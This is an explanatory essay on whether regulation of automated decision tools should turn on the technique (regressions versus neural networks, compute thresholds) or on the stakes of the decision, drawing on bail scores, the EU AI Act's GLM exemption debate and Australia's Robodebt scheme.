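# Should oversight of automated decisions depend on the sophistication of the model or on the stakes of the decision?

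## Risk scores, the decisions they inform and the ways a law can single them out

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date, harm a child or stop repaying a loan. Courts, child-protection agencies and lenders all use such scores, and many come from simple arithmetic. Someone looks up a few facts in a file, gives each fact a number of points, adds the points up and reads off a risk category. The total can help a judge decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Yet a law on artificial intelligence might not cover the points table, because such laws usually apply only to tools that count as AI, and a short sum on paper may not. The same law would cover a neural network that did the same job for the same judge.

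An instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score or risk category for use in a decision. An instrument is an actuarial tool if its weights come from statistics on past cases rather than from someone's judgement of what matters.

### From a regression to a points table

A regression is a formula that a statistician fits to past cases. For pretrial release, the statistician would collect the records of people whom courts had released, note which of them police later arrested, and let a computer search for the weights under which the formula best matches what happened. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up the weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. (Together with ordinary linear regression it belongs to a family of additive formulas called generalised linear models, or GLMs.)

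The result might look like this, with invented numbers. Every defendant starts at −2.0, the intercept. The score rises by 0.8 if the defendant is under 25, by 1.1 for three or more prior convictions, and by 0.7 for a missed court date. A 22-year-old with four prior convictions and a missed date scores −2.0 + 0.8 + 1.1 + 0.7 = 0.6. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into a probability, here about 65%. A defendant with none of these factors stays at −2.0, a probability of about 12%.

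Developers often convert the weights into whole-number points so that nobody has to calculate exponentials in court. One method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Under the formula above, being under 25 multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.2, having three or more convictions by 3.0, and having missed a court date by 2.0. Rounding these odds ratios gives 2, 3 and 2 points. Developers then set a cut-off, such as 5 points or more for "high risk".

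| Facts in the file | Probability from the regression | Points | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 12% | 0 | Not high risk |
| Missed court date | 21% | 2 | Not high risk |
| Under 25 | 23% | 2 | Not high risk |
| Three or more convictions | 29% | 3 | Not high risk |
| Under 25, missed court date | 38% | 4 | Not high risk |
| Three or more convictions, missed court date | 45% | 5 | High risk |
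| Under 25, three or more convictions | 48% | 5 | High risk |
| All three | 65% | 7 | High risk |

Odds ratios should be multiplied, so adding them is a shortcut. It loses little information here, because nobody with a higher probability gets fewer points than somebody with a lower one. The cut-off loses more. Defendants at 45% and 65% now get the same label, while one at 38% gets the opposite label.

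The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use before trial, was built in much this way. According to students and researchers at Stanford Law School (2019), Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp developed it for a private foundation from about 750,000 cases of defendants whom a court had released at some point. They tested hundreds of facts, kept nine, and set the points by rounding odds ratios from logistic regressions. The PSA's scale for new criminal activity runs from 0 to 13 points, which convert to a score from 1 to 6. In the developers' data, 10% of defendants who scored 1 went on to new criminal activity, compared with 55% of those who scored 6. In 2019 Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah used the PSA statewide. Few points tables are more consequential, and the PSA's weights are public.

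Rounding can introduce larger errors than it does in the invented example. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, compared several conversions on hospital data for predicting seizures. A logistic regression with four variables gave probabilities that differed from the observed rates by 4.4 percentage points on average. With unit weights, where every fact counts as plus or minus one, the average gap was 24.6 points, although the score still ranked patients about as well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* criticizes rounding more generally.

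 According to that 2018 critique of opaque models, rounding the weights of a logistic regression does not tend to produce accurate scoring systems.

A points table does not have to come from a regression. *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on building such tables, describes two traditional methods. Experts choose the points and only afterwards check them against data, or analysts pick the facts partly by hand and round regression weights. Ustun and Rudin add an algorithm that searches directly for the best whole-number table, and they call it machine learning. A clerk holding the finished table could not tell which of these methods had produced it, which makes any law that depends on the method awkward to apply.

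Machine learning, broadly defined, covers any method that fits a model to data, including logistic regression. In arguments about oversight, the term usually means the more flexible methods, such as neural networks and tree ensembles (large collections of decision trees whose answers the program combines). In the regression above, being under 25 adds 0.8 regardless of what else is in the file, but a tree ensemble can learn that youth matters a great deal for someone who has missed a court date and hardly at all for anyone else. Statisticians call this an interaction. They can include one in a regression if they think of it first, while a flexible method finds interactions by itself and may find very many.

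Neural networks can also build their own features from raw data, through layers with many parameters, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain. The finished model has no line that adds 2 points if the defendant is under 25. An analyst can change a defendant's age and see how the output changes, but the effect may differ from one defendant to the next.

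### Measuring the errors

Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants and police later arrest 300 of them. The points table had flagged 200 people as high risk, of whom police arrested 110. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the score flagged, here 90 out of 700, or 13%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the score did not flag, here 190 out of 300, or 63%. Predictive parity holds when a high-risk flag is right equally often in each group. The flag here is right 55% of the time overall (110 out of 200), so under predictive parity it would be right 55% of the time for both white and Black defendants. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect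 ranking.

These measures are easy to confuse. In the example, the false positive rate is 13% but 45% of the flags are wrong, because the two figures divide the same 90 people by different totals. Lowering the cut-off from 5 points to 4 would flag more of the people whom police later arrest, but also more of those they don't. The AUC wouldn't change, because it depends only on how the scores rank people.

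The PSA's violence scale can rank defendants usefully without reliably predicting what any one of them will do. According to Stanford Law School, 1.3% of defendants in the lowest band and 11.1% in the highest went on to new violent criminal activity. The rate in the highest band is more than eight times the rate in the lowest, but about eight in nine people in the highest band did not go on to such activity. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts that use the tool, defines the outcome as a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime.

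### Bail, child protection and credit

Recidivism instruments, which estimate the risk of reoffending, are the oldest of the tools at issue. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of parole in Illinois that scored each prisoner from 0 to 21 and used the score to estimate the probability of success or failure on parole. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) lists several successors, including the Salient Factor Score and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, and describes the tools of its day as mostly logistic regressions with some ad hoc rounding. Researchers have argued most over COMPAS, a commercial product.

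Judges consult such scores when they set bail or pass sentence, and parole boards and probation officers consult them later. The score alone does not decide the outcome. Before a court system adopts the PSA, for instance, local officials must write a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, which APPR calls a Release Conditions Matrix, and the judge remains free to depart from it. A false positive can keep a harmless defendant in jail for weeks, and perhaps lead to the loss of a job or a home as well. A false negative harms whoever becomes the victim of the next offence.

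When somebody phones a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener has to decide, often with little information, whether to send an investigator to the family. In some places, the best known being Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the screener sees a risk score that software computes from public records. A score that is too high may lead to the investigation of a family that has done nothing wrong and, in the worst case, the removal of a child, while a score that is too low may leave a child in danger.

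Credit scoring became a commercial business in the 1950s, when firms began to sell lenders scorecards for loan applications. Lenders use the score to decide whether to lend, how much and at what price, and software often makes that decision without anyone reviewing the individual case. If the score is wrongly low, the lender may refuse the loan or charge more for it, while a wrongly high score can lose the lender money and leave the borrower with a debt he or she cannot repay. The harm can also extend well beyond one loan. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, regulates these scores on the grounds that they determine access to housing, electricity and telecommunications as well as to money.

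### Who has to do what

Oversight is a collective name for the duties that a law or policy places on the people who make or use an instrument. They may have to assess its likely effects before using it, test it, document how it works, tell people that a score played a part in their case, let a person review the result, hear appeals, and open the tool to audit. (The AI Act uses "human oversight" more narrowly, for the supervision of a system by people, which is only one of these duties.)

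All this takes money and staff time, and hardly any government wants to require it for every spreadsheet. The common compromise is risk-based regulation, which places the heaviest duties on the tools that could do the most harm and light duties or none on the rest. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) traces the template to a Canadian directive on automated decisions in the federal government. It spread after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Under that Act, the developer of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage risks continuously, use data of adequate quality, keep detailed documentation, and monitor the system after it reaches the market. According to the European Commission, most AI systems carry no duties under the Act.

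Under the AI Act, a tool must qualify as an AI system before its use can be classified as high-risk. Whether it qualifies depends largely on whether it "infers" how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that some automated decision-making systems therefore fall outside the Act altogether.

For the second question, the EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists uses that include evaluating a person's creditworthiness and, for law enforcement, assessing the risk that a person will reoffend. It does not mention child-protection investigations. Each entry covers only "AI systems", so a tool that fails the first question is not covered even if its use is listed. Under *Article 6*, a system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it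 does not materially influence the decision, but never if it profiles people. The European Commission considers that a recidivism tool in a criminal court does profile people and so cannot use this exemption.

If a European court uses the invented points table and the table is not an AI system, the inquiry under the Act ends before anyone considers what happens to the defendant. Other law, such as data-protection law, may still apply. If the court instead trains a tree ensemble on the same files and uses it for the same decisions, the Act plainly covers that kind of machine learning and the use is on the list, so the full set of high-risk duties applies from 2 December 2027. How often real tools are exempt depends on how regulators and courts read the definition of an AI system, and the Commission's guidance on simple statistical models is hard to interpret.

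Some evidence suggests that the gap is large. Bello y Villarino and colleagues examined 163 automated systems that government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, were using or developing in early 2024. Among the systems they could classify as AI or not under the EU's definition, 49 appeared to pose elevated risk under the state's own criteria. Of those 49, 29 did not meet the EU's definition, including a partly automated decision tree that helps the prison service classify inmates.

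The exact share, 29 in 49, is uncertain. One researcher coded the systems from short descriptions, and a second, who rechecked the risk ratings of 34 systems, agreed on 18, though the two directly contradicted each other on only four. Many of the exempt systems also seem to run on hand-written rules, so the finding is weaker evidence about regression scores than about automation in general. Even if the true share were much lower, checking first whether a system is AI would still exclude many tools that meet a government's own risk criteria.

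A law on automated decisions can apply whether or not a system is AI. Canada's directive, for example, covers automated systems in federal administrative decisions whatever technique they use. Legislators can attach duties to any of three triggers. A technique-based rule bases duties on the kind of model, as the AI Act's first question does. A stakes-based rule bases them on what the decision can do to the person, so a points table for bail and a neural network for bail carry the same duties. An autonomy-based rule bases them on how far the machine, rather than a person, determines the outcome, so software that refuses loans on its own carries heavier duties than a score that a judge is free to ignore.

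## The case for tying oversight to the technique

The most detailed recent case for a technique-based rule comes from European finance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the AI Act. Over the following months supervisors, actuaries, banks and insurers all asked for some form of exemption for generalized linear models (GLMs). These regression models are standard tools in credit and insurance, and the Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring as well as risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The groups all argued that the Act's heaviest duties address a problem that regressions do not have.

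### The European Central Bank's request

The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), which supervises the larger banks of the euro area, adopted an opinion on the package on 13 March. The ECB argues that banks need legal certainty about which techniques count as AI and which count as high-risk. It asks legislators to expressly exclude GLMs from the high-risk class when banks use them for credit scoring.

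The ECB argues that generalised linear models (GLMs) are "inherently interpretable and transparent". A GLM has "a limited and stable set of parameters", and standard statistical tools can measure how much each one affects the outcome. In the ECB's view, the heavier duties exist mainly for black boxes, meaning models whose workings people cannot follow, so applying them to a GLM would add cost and do little to reduce risk. It accepts, however, that regulators may need to assess the whole system when a GLM is part of a more complex AI system.

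The ECB already ties oversight to technique when banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. It sets stricter expectations for complex models and exempts generalised linear regressions from those expectations. Its request would extend that distinction from bank solvency to the treatment of loan applicants.

The opinion also describes a conflict between two bodies of law. Under the AI Act, the internal models banks use to calculate capital requirements are not high-risk, but credit-scoring systems are. Yet under EU banking law, a bank's internal model should play an essential role in approving credit, so the two are closely linked. A banking supervisor would assess the internal model and a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the AI Act) would assess the credit-scoring system, probably at different times, and the bank could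 receive contradictory instructions. The ECB thinks exchanging information would help but would not remove the cause.

This looks like a real problem, but it has little to do with GLMs, since a bank that scored applicants with a tree ensemble would face the same two authorities. The conflict is a reason to coordinate the authorities, or perhaps to exempt supervised banks, whatever technique they use.

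### Who else asked, and for what

In April the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) made a similar request in its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026). Focus Team Assicurazioni's *EIOPA* (2026), a memo by Italian lawyers, reproduces the amendment. Under it, AI systems for life and health insurance "relying solely on generalised linear models" and generalised additive models (GAMs) "under human supervision" would no longer be classed as high-risk. A GAM replaces fixed weights with curves, so the effect of age can fall and then rise again. It is unclear whether human supervision is a condition for both kinds of model or only for GAMs.

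EIOPA's complaint about overlapping rules predates the omnibus. In a July 2022 letter to legislators, EIOPA (2022) asked for a full impact assessment before the Act listed any insurance use as high-risk. After the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the omnibus in May 2026, EIOPA published a further *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026) on 10 July, with the letter addressed to the Commission. That same month, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) was still asking for a carve-out, now through the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems.

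The German Association of Actuaries wants a broader exclusion. Its statement of 8 June, *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026), argues that GLMs and GAMs are not AI systems, which would take them out of the Act altogether and not only out of its high-risk class. It would also exclude several other methods, including cluster analysis. German banks and insurers make the same argument about regressions in the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a paper of 23 April on behalf of about 2,500 companies. They wrote it because they saw signs that the EU's AI Office might abandon an earlier, more favourable reading of the law.

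The ECB and EIOPA are public supervisors, while the German banks and insurers are regulated firms that would bear the cost of compliance. The actuaries' associations represent people who build and check these models. The supervisors' support probably deserves the most weight because an exemption would not save them compliance costs, although it would leave them as the main authorities over models they already know well. The statements are also not fully independent of one another. The German actuaries cite both supervisors, and the Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA's call* (2026) says EIOPA's letter reflects positions the association has long advocated.

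### Readable parameters

The German actuaries illustrate readability with an invented formula for motor insurance. It predicts how many claims a driver will make in a year:

log(claims) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × annual mileage + 0.18 × regional class + 0.14 × vehicle class

For a 40-year-old who drives 10,000 a year, in regional class 3 and vehicle class 4, the terms add up to −2.95, which corresponds to about 0.052 claims a year, or one every 19 years. Driving another 10,000 a year adds 0.45 to the sum, which raises expected claims by 57%. The increase is 57% for every other driver too, because the formula has no interactions. The actuaries compare the formula with a neural network fitted to the same data. The network's predictions rise and fall irregularly with age, and no single parameter explains why.

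The formula also contains an error that a reader can find. It lowers expected claims by about 2.5% for every year of age, but an actuary would expect them to rise again among very old drivers. Anyone who knows the subject can see this in the age term and correct it before the insurer quotes a price. A similar error in a neural network might go unnoticed until someone happened to test it on 85-year-olds. This is probably the best reason to treat techniques differently.

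Readability, then, makes mistakes easier to find, but that justifies an exemption only if someone with the power to act can see the weights and knows what to look for. If a vendor keeps its regression secret, a defendant has no more to read than with a neural network. The formula must also be short, because in a regression with hundreds of overlapping inputs, the weight can be divided among them almost arbitrarily. Finally, opacity must be the main source of harm, which it was not in the invented bail example, where anyone could read the points table but 45% of its high-risk flags were wrong.

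### Reproducible and fixed in use

A generalized linear model (GLM) always gives the same output for the same inputs, so an applicant's lawyer can recalculate the score and check it in an appeal. But this consistency covers only the step from recorded facts to score, and two clerks who record the same applicant's facts differently can still get different scores.

Like a generalised linear model (GLM), a trained tree ensemble usually gives the same output for the same input. Reproducibility therefore favours GLMs only over systems with some randomness in their answers, such as many language models, or systems that keep learning. It gives a lender very little reason to choose a regression over a tree ensemble.

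Much the same is true of self-adjustment. The German Association of Actuaries points out that a GLM does not change between updates, and that people control each update by respecifying the model, re-estimating it on data they have chosen, validating it and checking that the results are plausible. This argument holds as long as the model stays fixed and somebody reviews each new version, but a bank can freeze a tree ensemble too. Fixed weights can also become outdated. If police change whom they arrest, a bail formula will keep reflecting the old pattern until someone refits it.

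The German banks and insurers concede that a logistic regression can be the last step of a larger system that retrains regularly and generates its own inputs, and that such a system may well count as AI. The German Banking Industry Committee conclude that the decisive difference lies "not in the method" but in whether the model belongs to a stable, traceable decision logic. That test is sensible, but it applies to the whole system and fits poorly with their request to exclude regressions by name. Readability is the only clear difference between a stand-alone regression and a frozen tree ensemble.

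### Existing supervision and scarce attention

Banks already have to manage their models. The German paper lists independent review of a model's design and data, documented assumptions, version control, regular tests against actual outcomes, and an audit trail. The AI Act would require some of the same work, which the banks call duplicate regulation. Insurers make the same argument about Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers' finances and governance, and about the rules on selling insurance.

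The objection succeeds if the existing rules protect the same people from the same harm and somebody enforces them for that purpose. The ECB's own opinion gives reason to doubt this, since it states that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the AI Act. The ECB's mandate covers the safety and soundness of banks. A bank that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower loses a little profit, while the borrower may lose a home. A supervisor worried about bank failures can therefore be satisfied with a model that treats some applicants badly. The insurers' version of the objection is somewhat stronger, because insurance law also has rules on how customers are treated.

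The Act already removes some of the duplication by treating banks as complying with certain of its provisions when they meet similar duties under financial law. The European Central Bank welcomes this because it prevents double reporting. More importantly for bail and child protection, the argument depends on a sector already having a strong supervisor. A county may apply other checks to its child-protection score, but insurance rules such as Solvency II do not cover it.

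The last argument is that regulators have limited staff, and reviewing familiar regressions leaves them less time for systems that nobody understands. The German actuaries want supervisors to concentrate on "systems that are difficult to scrutinise from the outside". They also warn that imposing the same duties on simple and complex models would push firms towards the complex ones.

This argument works only if the exempt tools do less harm in total, not just carry less risk each. Suppose a regression wrongly refuses 1% of 5 million loan applicants and a neural network wrongly refuses 5% of 100,000. The network is five times as likely to fail any one applicant, but the regression harms 50,000 people and the network 5,000. The German banks cite the widespread use of regressions as a reason to exempt them, since compliance costs multiply with each model, but widespread use also increases the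 number of people a bad model affects.

A more modest version of the argument would justify lighter duties for readable models, but not exempting them from review. If an inspector can check a short formula in a day but needs a month for a neural network, the law can reasonably require less testing and documentation for the formula. In an earlier consultation, even the European actuaries argued that GLMs should stay out of the high-risk class unless they have direct, significant effects on people's rights without human review. That exception depends on both the stakes of the decision and the role of the machine.

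### A definition that includes an average

Technique-based rules also appeal to people who worry that a broad definition of AI has no clear limit. The economist Avi Goldfarb raised this concern with the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons during the 44th Parliament. He said the definition then under discussion covered any prediction model, and that "an average or a regression is a prediction model", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A shop that orders bread based on last month's average sales would be using AI under that definition.

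Goldfarb instead proposed listing the techniques that the law covers. It would apply when somebody uses genetic algorithms, neural networks, machine learning "or another AI technique" to produce content or reach decisions. The open-ended last item would let the law cover new methods without regulating centuries-old statistical methods.

He is right that a definition this broad covers trivial calculations. But his wording does not settle the difficult case, because machine learning in the broad sense includes logistic regression. The shop's average also does not need an exemption based on technique, because a law confined to decisions about bail, child protection or credit would not apply to the bread order, whatever method produced it.

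### Compute thresholds for general-purpose models

The case for tying oversight to the technique is stronger when a model has no single intended use. The same language model can draft a letter, write software or help someone plan a cyberattack, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. Legislators who want duties to apply before release must therefore base them on some property of the model itself. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

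Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

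Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it in advance, whereas capabilities become clear only through testing. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, relies on this by covering developers who have only begun training a model but intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

The main criticism is that compute is a poor and worsening measure of what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) gives several reasons. Better training methods produce equally capable models with fewer operations. Developers can also distil a large model, which means training a small one to imitate it, and get much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and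 a threshold based on training compute leaves this out. Two equally capable models can therefore face different rules.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also grows. The think tank cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 will by 2030. No model on the market had crossed that threshold when a US executive order introduced it in 2023. In the EU, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ operations, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite requests from experts and governments. The Act gives the Commission the power to update it.

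These thresholds nevertheless remain in force. In October 2026, *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) listed them as 10²⁵ in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Illinois's law matches California's. The original version of New York's law also covered distilled models, which would have closed one of the gaps, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

The United States has no federal equivalent. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December a revised version was one of three serious bills before Congress, alongside the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law.

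### Why the argument does not carry over to a risk score

Legislators use compute as a proxy because they cannot observe the harm that a general-purpose model might do across all its possible uses. A bail score has one known use, so an official can assess the stakes directly instead of estimating them from the size of the model. The official can ask what happens to a defendant with a high score, how often the score is wrong and who reviews it.

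Compute would be a useless guide. Fitting nine weights to 750,000 cases, roughly the scale of the PSA, takes on the order of a billion operations, about 10 quadrillion times fewer than the EU threshold. A tree ensemble trained on the same cases would need far more operations but still fall far below the threshold.

Frontier models and simple scoring tools can also cause different harms. The US frontier laws define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A points table cannot help anyone make a weapon, though it can cause the wrong person to be kept in jail. The Center for Data Innovation notes that rules against discrimination and misuse of data apply to how people use a system, not how they build it.

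## The case for tying oversight to the stakes of the decision

Supporters of stakes-based rules argue that the harm from a wrong score depends on what the official decides, which records the decision rests on, and whether anyone will correct a mistake. None of these depends on the kind of model. A defendant whom a judge jails because of a wrong score spends the same weeks in jail whether a points table or a neural network produced it. A clerk's error in an arrest record distorts the scores of both a regression and a tree ensemble, and an appeal that takes six months comes too late with either one.

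Supporters can accept lighter testing for a short, readable formula, but they want the stakes to determine whether anyone inspects it at all.

### Flaws that regressions share

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) provides the most systematic support for tying oversight to stakes. The paper introduces the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. This definition depends mainly on how a system is used. It excludes software that decides where to send police patrols, because those decisions are about places, and software that grades essays by imitating human graders, because it predicts nothing about the future.

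The definition does mention a technique, machine learning, but it uses the term broadly, since the paper's examples include the PSA. The condition mainly excludes rules written by hand, and the paper concedes that a very simple model can resemble them.

The paper opens with an invented state that replaces its minimum driving age with a statistical estimate of each applicant's accident risk. Wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict accidents, so the scheme disadvantages poorer teenagers, and some families move house to improve their children's chances. Because accidents are rare, the developers use speeding violations as a substitute, and safety improves less than they promised. These problems would be much the same whether the state used a regression or a neural network, which the paper does not specify.

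Wang and colleagues list seven recurring flaws. Six of them affect both regressions and neural networks, though not always to the same degree.

Officials may have an accurate prediction and still not know what to do. A score can show that a defendant will probably miss a court date without showing whether a reminder would be enough, and research that the paper cites found that reminders do reduce missed appearances. The decision can also change the outcome, since higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. A model fitted to past cases learns what happened under the decisions officials actually made, not what would have happened under different ones, however many layers it has.

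Developers also have to predict something they can measure. Pretrial tools predict arrests because nobody records every crime. The Allegheny child-protection tool predicts foster placements and repeat referrals because nobody can observe all maltreatment. ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra medical care, predicts healthcare costs as a substitute for needs. But people with poor access to doctors can be very ill and cost little. A more flexible model might predict costs better, but costs would still differ from needs.

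The people a tool scores may also differ from the people in its data. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool, so its thresholds lead to too much detention. People's futures are also hard to predict beyond a certain point, with or without machine learning. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these two problems apart. Epic, a healthcare software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but a later study measured 0.63.

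The last two shared flaws are unequal errors and gaming. If two groups have different rates of the outcome, no model, simple or complex, can produce probabilities that are correct for both groups and also give them equal false positive rates, unless it predicts perfectly. People also change their behaviour to improve a score, for instance by opening store credit cards that don't improve their ability to repay a loan. A published points table is probably easier to game than a secret neural network.

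Technique matters more for the remaining flaw, which is that people cannot effectively contest the result. A short formula makes contesting a decision easier, but the paper also discusses a proposed model with 3,305 inputs for allocating surgery, which a patient could hardly understand even if it were a logistic regression. None of the eight tools the paper examines in detail seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision.

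The paper's evidence is weaker than its main conclusion, which is that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight tools, but they chose the tools for their importance and documentation and did the rating themselves. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, all seven ratings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. A flawed tool may also be better than the judge or clerk it replaces. The abstract of the 2024 journal version replaces "presumptively illegitimate" with the slightly more cautious claim that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

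Most of the flaws enter when people choose an outcome to predict, collect the data and attach a decision to the score. Developers take those steps for a regression too, and this narrower claim is enough to support stakes-based rules.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, replaced manual income checks with an automated calculation based on annual income data from the tax office. The calculation did not even use a regression. According to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens political party, the cabinet approved the scheme in 2015, its online platform started in September 2016, and the government expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

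Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax data covered a whole year. The system therefore divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income every fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $200. (These rules are invented, and simpler than the real ones.) A worker has no job for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $600 in each. She then finds work at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her annual earnings are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system applies that average to the fortnights when she was on benefit, and calculates that she was entitled to only 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $200 in each. It bills her $5,200 for 13 overpayments of $400, although she owes nothing.

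The division is correct, but the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight is false. Averaging is harmless for someone with steady pay all year. It fails for casual and seasonal workers and anyone who loses a job halfway through the year, which describes many people who claim unemployment benefits.

Through the robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each (The New Daily, 2023). A court confirmed in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. The government also cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that about 125,000 people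 would share another A$475 million before the end of the year. It added that some victims went without food and that some died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. In the preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

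The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under that framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, how the automation works, and outside experts would be able to examine the "business rules and algorithms". The Commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. These proposals apply to automation whether or not it involves AI.

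*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) points out that the Australian government's mandatory AI policy, updated in December 2025, does not cover tools that are not AI. Chaney, an independent member of parliament, says most automated decision-making in government uses such tools, as Robodebt did. A department could therefore rebuild Robodebt's calculation without being subject to the policy.

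The Netherlands had a similar scandal with more advanced technology. Wang and colleagues describe a predictive algorithm that led to false accusations of welfare fraud against 30,000 parents and left families with debts of up to hundreds of thousands of euros. Bello y Villarino and colleagues note in their New South Wales study that the Dutch algorithms could learn. A law limited to AI would have covered the Dutch scheme but not the Australian one, although both demanded money from people who did not owe it.

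Robodebt is weaker evidence that an assessment would have prevented the harm. The scheme was already illegal, and according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commissioner accused the head of the responsible department of knowing that averaging would require a change in the law and doing nothing about it. Officials who ignore such a serious legal problem could also treat an impact assessment as a formality. Only two of the commissioner's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions, while many of the others concern legal advice, the ombudsman and the conduct of public servants. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) likewise conclude in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the best protection is a strong culture of ethics and systems of accountability.

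Requiring the department to publish the formula might still have helped. A welfare lawyer could then have found the false assumption in minutes, and an independent auditor could have objected without the department's cooperation. But Robodebt also removed people from the process, so supporters of autonomy-based rules can cite it too.

### How to grade the stakes

A workable rule needs a way to tell high stakes from low ones. The obvious criterion is severity. Wang and colleagues contrast jail before trial with an algorithm that chooses who receives holiday adverts. They also ask whether the decision imposes a burden or grants an opportunity, and how much choice the person has. A defendant cannot pick a different court, whereas somebody who fails one employer's screening can usually apply to another.

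Assessing the stakes of a decision means considering how many people it affects as well as how severely it affects each of them. A debt of A$2,000 looks modest beside a month in jail, so severity alone would understate the harm Robodebt did. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who prepare Australian legislation, warns of "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period". One wrong formula makes the same mistake in every similar case, whereas a thousand clerks make different mistakes, some of which cancel out or come to light when colleagues compare files.

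Another criterion is whether the harm can be reversed. The Australian government could refund the money, but it couldn't undo the years of hunger and fear. The last criterion is people's ability to contest a decision, which determines how long a mistake lasts. Applying the four criteria to some familiar decisions might give the following grades.

| Decision | Severity of a mistake | Reversibility | People exposed | Ability to contest |
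|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail before trial | Very high | Low, since nobody can return the time | Everyone the court scores | A hearing, but no choice of court |
| Investigation of a family | High, and very high if a child is removed | Low after a removal | Families that somebody reports | Poor if the family cannot see the score |
| Refusal of a loan | Moderate to high | Fair, if another lender says yes | Often millions | Better where lenders use different scores |
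| Robodebt notice | Moderate on average, very high for some | Money only, after years | Hundreds of thousands | Poor |
| Holiday advert | Negligible | Complete | Often millions | Hardly needed |

Averaging the columns would be a mistake, because a very bad grade for severity should be enough on its own to trigger the heavy duties. Jailing ten people wrongly is serious even though ten is a small number. The holiday advert shows that a large number of people should not trigger those duties without some real harm to each of them.

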